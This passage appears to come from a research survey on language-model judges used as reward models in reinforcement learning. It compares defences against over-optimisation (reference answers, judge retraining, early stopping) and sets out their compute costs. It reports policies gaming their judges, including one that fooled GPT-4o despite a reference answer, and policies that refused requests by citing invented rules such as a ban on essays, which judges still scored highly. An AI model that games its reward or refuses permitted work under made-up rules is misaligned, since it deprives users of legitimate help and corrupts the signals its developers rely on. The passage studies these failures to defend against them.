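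The search covers only the 5% of training pairs that the judge ranks most confidently, and it increases the data by about a tenth. On average, the new judges were more robust when another model made answers wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled them. They were slightly less robust to changes in capitalisation. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset (about three of the 512 test pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (about nine).

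Pathmanathan and Huang also trained policies with PPO and DPO. Gemini rated the answers from policies trained with the repaired judge as somewhat less harmful than those from policies trained with the unrepaired one, and the answers were about as fluent and varied. These runs don't show whether a repaired judge resists over-optimisation for longer, because the PPO runs stopped early and the team didn't compare the judge's score with a gold score during training. They also don't claim to have found every flaw.

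All the judges were scalar reward models. The search would take a lot of compute with a reasoning judge because it needs a score for every candidate token. With ten candidates at each step, a 200-token answer takes 2,000 scores. The high-effort judges that Liu and colleagues trained at Meta wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per judgement, so finding a single mis-scored answer could take about two million tokens. Collecting answers from an actual policy run and relabelling them would take less compute.

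### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge can check the policy's answer against a reference, which is a good answer to the same prompt. In open-ended tasks the reference is only one of many good answers, so the judge also needs instructions for using it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) told judges to check facts against the reference and penalise anything it didn't contain. The judges picked the better of two answers without reasoning. Across 11 judges and five test sets, their accuracy averaged 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for the team's best prompt without a reference. An earlier prompt that asked for a chain of thought and gave no reference reached 71.2%.

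For training, DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts for about $40 in total. Each policy first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five answers per prompt, compared all ten pairs itself, and trained with DPO on its best and worst answers. The table gives the results in percent. ArmoRM is a scalar reward model trained on preference data.

| Judge for the DPO stage | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
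|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| The policy, without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The policy, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

References added 2.3 to 4.9 points on Arena-Hard and about 5 on AlpacaEval, although the smallest gain is within the margin of error. References written by the weaker GPT-4o-mini also helped, but with them the Llama policy reached only 44.4% on AlpacaEval, so reference quality matters a lot.

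This experiment provides little evidence about over-optimisation. The policy generated all its training answers before DPO and trained on them only once, so it could not find a way to exploit the judge and then develop it further. Language models scored the answers on both benchmarks.

Rentschler and Roberts provide better evidence, because they trained their policies well past the point of collapse. When the judge was given the correct answer on 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable. With only 1%, it slipped slightly. They suggest that a few checkable cases anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The form of the reward may also help explain why so few were enough. If a trick raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99, the reward rises by about 0.1. If the judge has the correct answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001 for a wrong one, the reward is about −9. One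 such penalty can outweigh many small gains, especially as their algorithm doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, so it might need more references for the same protection.

Models trained against a judge that had the reference answer also didn't refuse to give any of the former-state capitals they had known. But references don't protect completely. In Su's experiment, a policy fooled GPT-4o even though GPT-4o had the reference answer.

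None of these judges reasoned before its verdict. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, reasoning judges compared the policies' answers with reference answers, and one policy still collapsed. But the policies' answers had to beat the references, and the judges weren't told to treat a reference as a model of a good answer. It would be worth testing whether that instruction makes judges harder to game. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a model answer that contained the requested essay might have exposed the invented ban on essays by suggesting that the request was allowed.

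### Retraining the judge during the run

Gao and colleagues blamed over-optimisation mainly on answers unlike any in the judge's training data. The obvious response is to label some of the policy's latest answers and add them to that data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining among the established defences. WebRL, a system that trains models to use websites, does something similar. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), its reward model learns from the current policy's attempts, which keeps the judge closer to what the policy is doing. The survey still describes robustness under long training as an open problem.

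Retraining helps only if the new labels are right. If Liu and colleagues had asked their gold judge to relabel the refusals based on invented rules, the training judge would have learned to reward them even more reliably. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a judge and a policy that keep adapting to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

Changing the judge along with the policy offers no protection by itself. Rentschler and Roberts compared a judge that always matched the current policy with one frozen at the start, and found little difference in accuracy. The collapse in their longer runs happened with the changing judge, which had received no new labels. None of these sources describes retraining a reasoning judge during a policy run.

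### Stopping on a second judge's signal

If the gold score rises and then falls, a developer can keep a separate judge out of training, have it score the policy at intervals, and go back to the version it rated highest. This adds little work, since Liu and colleagues' gold judge scored 1,000 answers at each check, no more than their policy wrote in a single training step. A KL penalty has a similar effect to stopping early, but it doesn't respond to drops in quality.

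Stopping training at the right time can matter more than the choice of judge. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, one policy trained against a fine-tuned reasoning judge fell so far from its peak that it ended with a gold rating of 501, below the 542 of a policy trained against the same judge model without fine-tuning. A developer who compared only the final policies would conclude that fine-tuning the judge was harmful.

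But the second judge's scores have to fall when the answers get worse. Liu and colleagues' gold judge would never have stopped their run, and GPT-4.1 might not have either, since both gave the useless answers high scores. Where some answers can be checked, true accuracy is a much better signal for when to stop. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping based on accuracy avoids the collapse but doesn't fix the judge's weakness, so the next policy can still exploit it.

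Choosing among versions also puts some pressure on the second judge. The version with the highest score is likely to be one that the judge happened to overrate. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for choosing among K answers, and the same mathematics applies to versions of a policy. If the judge's errors have standard deviation s and tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the chosen version's score is too high by at most

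s × √(2 log K)

on average, apart from any error that affects all versions equally. For the 47 snapshots in one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, that is up to 2.8 standard deviations. Scoring more answers per snapshot reduces the random part of the error but leaves any consistent taste for a particular style. Such selection may partly explain why their non-reasoning judges' lead shrank when another model compared the stories. A developer can avoid the inflated estimate by having a third judge, or people, assess the chosen version.

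### What judging costs

Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train the policy, and another four to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. They also limited their reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of the compute required, while their non-reasoning judges went up to 14 billion.

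Pairwise comparison requires many more verdicts than pointwise scoring. Eight answers need 8 pointwise scores, but comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Sixteen answers need 16 pointwise scores, but 120 comparisons, or 240 in both orders. Adding other defences multiplies these counts. The table again uses an assumed 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, though pairwise reasoning may be longer or shorter.

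| Method for eight answers | Verdicts | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One pointwise score each | 8 | 7,900 |
| Each pair once | 28 | 27,500 |
| Four pointwise judges | 32 | 31,400 |
| Five pointwise scores each | 40 | 39,300 |
| Each pair in both orders | 56 | 55,000 |
| Each pair in both orders, five votes | 280 | 275,000 |

In practice, Liu and colleagues' pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training on the same hardware.

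Retraining a judge takes 10–20% of the compute of a policy run, plus the cost of new labels. The paper's reasoning judges needed two or three passes of distillation, at about 10 hours each on eight GPUs, then 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning, at about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 GPUs. The total is between 800 and 1,520 GPU-hours.

### Spending the same computation on a larger judge

A developer could instead spend the computation on a larger judge that scores directly. Multiplying a judge's parameters by the number of tokens it reads and writes gives a rough measure of its computation. If the prompt and answer together have 1,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter judge that writes 982 tokens of reasoning does about as much arithmetic as an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes only a score. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge does slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter direct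 one.

On this estimate, Liu and colleagues' experiment includes some roughly fair comparisons, and even the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did better than the 14-billion-parameter direct one by the gold judge's scores. But those scores were a poor guide to quality, and the estimate counts arithmetic rather than GPU time. A model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, which uses GPUs less efficiently. If writing a token takes five times as much GPU time as reading one, the smaller reasoning judge uses as much GPU time as a direct judge with about 24 billion parameters. Neither main experiment trained a policy against a direct judge that large.

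By contrast, Raychev and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter direct judge produced better-rated policies than any of their reasoning judges. They say they did not equalise computation across the judges.

Using a larger judge may not help on its own, either. In the single-judge runs from *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, produced a better medical policy than Qwen3-235B or gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini also graded that benchmark, which may have raised its policy's score. But on the science questions with known answers, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini scored 40.0%, compared with 34.5% for the one trained against the far more expensive DeepSeek-V3.1.
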